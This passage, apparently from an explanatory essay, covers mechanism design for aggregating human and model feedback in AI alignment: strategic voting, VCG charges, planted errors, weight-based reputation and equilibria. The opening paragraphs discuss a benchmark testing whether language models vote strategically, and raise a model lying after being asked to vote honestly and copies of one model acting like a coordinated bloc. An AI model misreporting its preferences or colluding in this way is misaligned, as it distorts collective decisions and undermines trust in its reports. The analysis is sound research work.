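Ghafouri and colleagues note that language models increasingly replace human evaluators. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether models vote strategically, but reports no results for any language model.

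The benchmark contains 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five alternatives, under five voting rules. The model receives a preference ranking, the other four ballots and the rule, and then votes. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, to see whether a lie would have helped. The prompt has four versions. One asks for an honest vote, another asks the model to get the best winner it can, a third stresses that honesty matters in collective decisions, and the last describes the model as an expert on voting.

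So far the paper gives only reference points for later tests. In elections where a lie can help, a random ballot helps 22 percent of the time. The figure is 13 percent under Borda and 30 percent under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes.

Checking 120 ballots should be easy for current models, so we would learn little from a model succeeding when told to win. It would be more worrying if a model lied after being asked to vote honestly. Even that would differ considerably from reward learning, where a model annotator doesn't normally see the other labels and isn't given a ranking. The more immediate problem may be that copies of one model tend to share the same preferences. A thousand labels from such copies can have the same effect as votes from an organised group, even if no copy votes strategically.

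### Charging people for their influence

The earlier limits on welfare assume no payments. With payments, a method can choose the policy with the highest welfare and still make honesty everyone's best choice, by charging each person for any welfare their report takes away from the others. Economists call this a VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

Suppose getting the careful response A instead of B is worth $12 to Ana, and getting B instead of A is worth $6 to Ben and $3 to Carol. The method picks A, because $12 is more than the $9 total for B. Without Ana it would have picked B, so she pays the $9 that Ben and Carol lose. Ben and Carol pay nothing, because A would still have won without either of them.

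| What happens | Winner | Liar's charge | Liar's gain, after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | A | – | Ana 3, Ben 0 |
| Ben claims $10 | B | $9 | Ben −3 |
| Ana claims $8 | B | $0 | Ana 0 |

The rule works in general because of how it sets the charge:

charge = (the others' best total without you) − (the others' total under the chosen policy).

Subtracting this payment from a person's own reward leaves them with the group's total reward minus an amount they can't affect. The method picks the policy with the highest reported total, so an honest report makes it maximise what that person wants.

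Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this approach to groups that each submit a reward model. They show that without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting when training maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with every report, so even a small lie changes it. Honesty is therefore best for a group only if no small change to the policy would benefit it. A VCG charge can account for the penalty by treating it as one more participant whose preferences the developer already knows.

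Kleine Buening and colleagues mention similar work by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) and by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024). Hao and Duan describe the first as combining personalised models with payments. The second is about advertisers who want to influence a model's answers. Payments suit advertisers because their stakes are financial, but they raise several problems for ordinary annotators, as the example with Ana, Ben and Carol shows.

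One problem is collusion. If Ben and Carol each claim that B is worth $13 to them, B wins by $26 to $12. Neither pays anything, because B would have won on the other's claim alone. Ana loses something worth $12 to her.

Annotators expect to be paid, so the developer would also have to give each of them a flat fee and deduct any charge from it. A charge is never more than the amount the person claimed to have at stake, so a large enough fee ensures that no annotator owes money. But with 1,000 annotators and stakes of up to $50, the fees could come to $50,000. The developer can't simply split each charge among the other annotators, because they could then gain by overstating their stakes. If Ben and Carol split Ana's $9 charge, Ben gets $4.50. By claiming $8 instead of $6, he leaves the result unchanged but raises Ana's charge to $11 and his own share to $5.50.

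The most basic difficulty is that comparisons don't measure what anything is worth in money. Suppose the developer values one unit of reward at $10, but it is worth $20 to Ana. She gains 1.2 units if policy A is chosen over policy B, and the others lose a total of 1.5. B wins if she is honest, but if she claims to gain 2 units, A wins and she pays $15 for something worth $24 to her. The developer could ask people for dollar amounts, but someone with little money may offer less for something that matters more to them. The policy with the highest dollar total might then not have the highest social welfare.

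### Paying for careful work

Payments can also reward effort, which might help with random answers. But paying for accuracy, the usual approach, gets more expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who check answers suggested by an AI assistant. The assistant is wrong with probability p, and an annotator's probability of catching an error rises with their effort e, which ranges from 0 to 1.

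In a simple version, that probability is e and the effort costs the annotator e²/2. If the developer pays R for every correct answer, extra effort earns the annotator more only when the assistant is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the annotator chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the developer must pay 5 per correct answer when the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including one that pays people for agreeing with each other, the cost grows without limit as p approaches zero.

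The proposed solution is to plant errors. If the developer makes the assistant give a wrong answer on 5 percent of tasks and pays the annotator a bonus of 10 for each planted error they correct, the annotator again chooses an effort of 0.5. The bonuses cost only 0.25 per task on average, however good the assistant is.

This works for tasks with a right answer. A developer can plant a reply that nearly everyone would reject and check whether Ben rejects it, but Ben can pass every such test and still exaggerate how much he prefers short replies. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* therefore treats effort and truthfulness as separate choices by the annotator.

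### Repeated rounds

A developer that collects feedback again and again can reward honesty with influence instead of money. In the mechanism proposed by Hao and Duan, workers report how likely they think it is that one of two responses is correct, and the platform uses a weighted average of their reports. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Once the platform learns the truth, it updates each worker's weight:

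new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how harshly errors count. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first response is correct. If he reports 60 percent, his expected squared error is 0.24. If he reports 100 percent, it is 0.40. Reporting what he believes always gives the lowest expected error, so it also preserves the most weight.

Many other ways of rewarding accuracy lack this property. In an example from Hao and Duan, a rule gives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, Ben's expected weight is 0.3 if he is honest and 0.6 if he reports 80 percent. Hedge also gives workers with strong preferences a reason to exaggerate. It multiplies the weight by e^(−η × squared error), and with η = 1, someone who believes 80 percent does best by reporting about 90.

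Hao and Duan measure the platform's performance by its regret, meaning its total squared error minus that of the most accurate worker. With k workers and T rounds, and a suitable α, they prove that the regret is at most

3√(T × ln(k)/2).

The regret grows with √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With ten workers, the bound is 0.32 per round after 100 rounds and 0.032 after 10,000. With weekly updates, which Hao and Duan give as an example, 100 rounds take about two years. A platform that ignored its workers and always answered 50 percent would have an average squared error of 0.25, which is below the 0.32 bound, so the guarantee is not yet useful at that point, although the mechanism may do much better in practice.

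The honesty result also depends on Hao and Duan's assumption that annotators want as much weight as possible over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real annotators care about the final policy. An annotator who does could report accurately for years to build up weight, then use that weight to influence the policy by lying on a question that matters to them. In the last round, lying can't reduce their future weight because no rounds remain.

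Above all, the mechanism needs a true answer to compare reports with. Hao and Duan's main example is a navigation app that asks users whether a road is congested and later checks their answers against sensors in the road. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check, and nothing comparable could show whether Ana or Ben is right about brevity. Hao and Duan also show that if the mechanism treats the majority's answer as the truth, workers can increase their weight by siding with the majority. A minority would then have to hide its views to keep its influence.

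### Honesty when the others are honest

A weaker guarantee than strategyproofness is that honesty is an equilibrium, so each person's best choice is to be honest if everyone else is. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, honesty only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the others' preferences.

The weaker requirement can make the standard pipeline look much safer. Suppose Ana submits a ranking under the Borda rule and thinks that every ranking is equally likely for each of the other annotators. To her, a response's chance of winning depends only on where she ranks it and never falls when she moves it up, so she does best by ranking the responses in her true order. Burying a rival makes sense only if she knows which rival is popular, but many annotators can guess that. Even someone with no idea what the others think can still gain by hiding how often they wavered.

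The median of estimated rewards also needs less data if honesty only has to be an equilibrium, because Ana's comparisons then have to cover only the policy that honest reports lead to, instead of every corner of the box.

In the earlier example with 99 comparisons of one kind and one of another, the coverage coefficient was 10 for the worst policy but 1 for the cautious, long one. If honest reports lead to the cautious, long policy, the bound on Ana's gain is ten times smaller, an improvement that would otherwise take a hundred times as many comparisons. The advantage shrinks if the group is almost evenly split on a feature, because noise could then change which policy is chosen, and the comparisons would have to cover both policies.

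An equilibrium guarantee is only as good as annotators' confidence that the others will be honest, and the same method may have other equilibria. Suppose a developer pays annotators $1 whenever two of them agree. If Ana and Ben answer the painkiller question honestly, they agree 42 percent of the time. If both always pick whichever response comes first, they always agree, without having to read the question. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* includes a requirement called "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", presumably to exclude outcomes like this. Honesty isn't an equilibrium under the $1 rule either. If Ana is honest, Ben can raise his chance of payment from 42 to 77 percent by always picking A, the response he likes less.

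Without a mechanism that encourages honesty, everyone may lie in equilibrium. *influencer war* models people who supply data to language models in order to sway them, building on an example by Park and colleagues in which data providers report untruthfully. In every equilibrium of this model, almost all of these people exaggerate as much as they can. Likewise, when the developer set the refusal dial to the mean of the reports, Ana, Ben and Carol each reported one end of the dial or the other.

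Organised groups are a problem even when honesty is an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one person lying alone. Ben and Carol can gain by agreeing to lie even if neither could gain alone, as they did when each claimed that B was worth $13.
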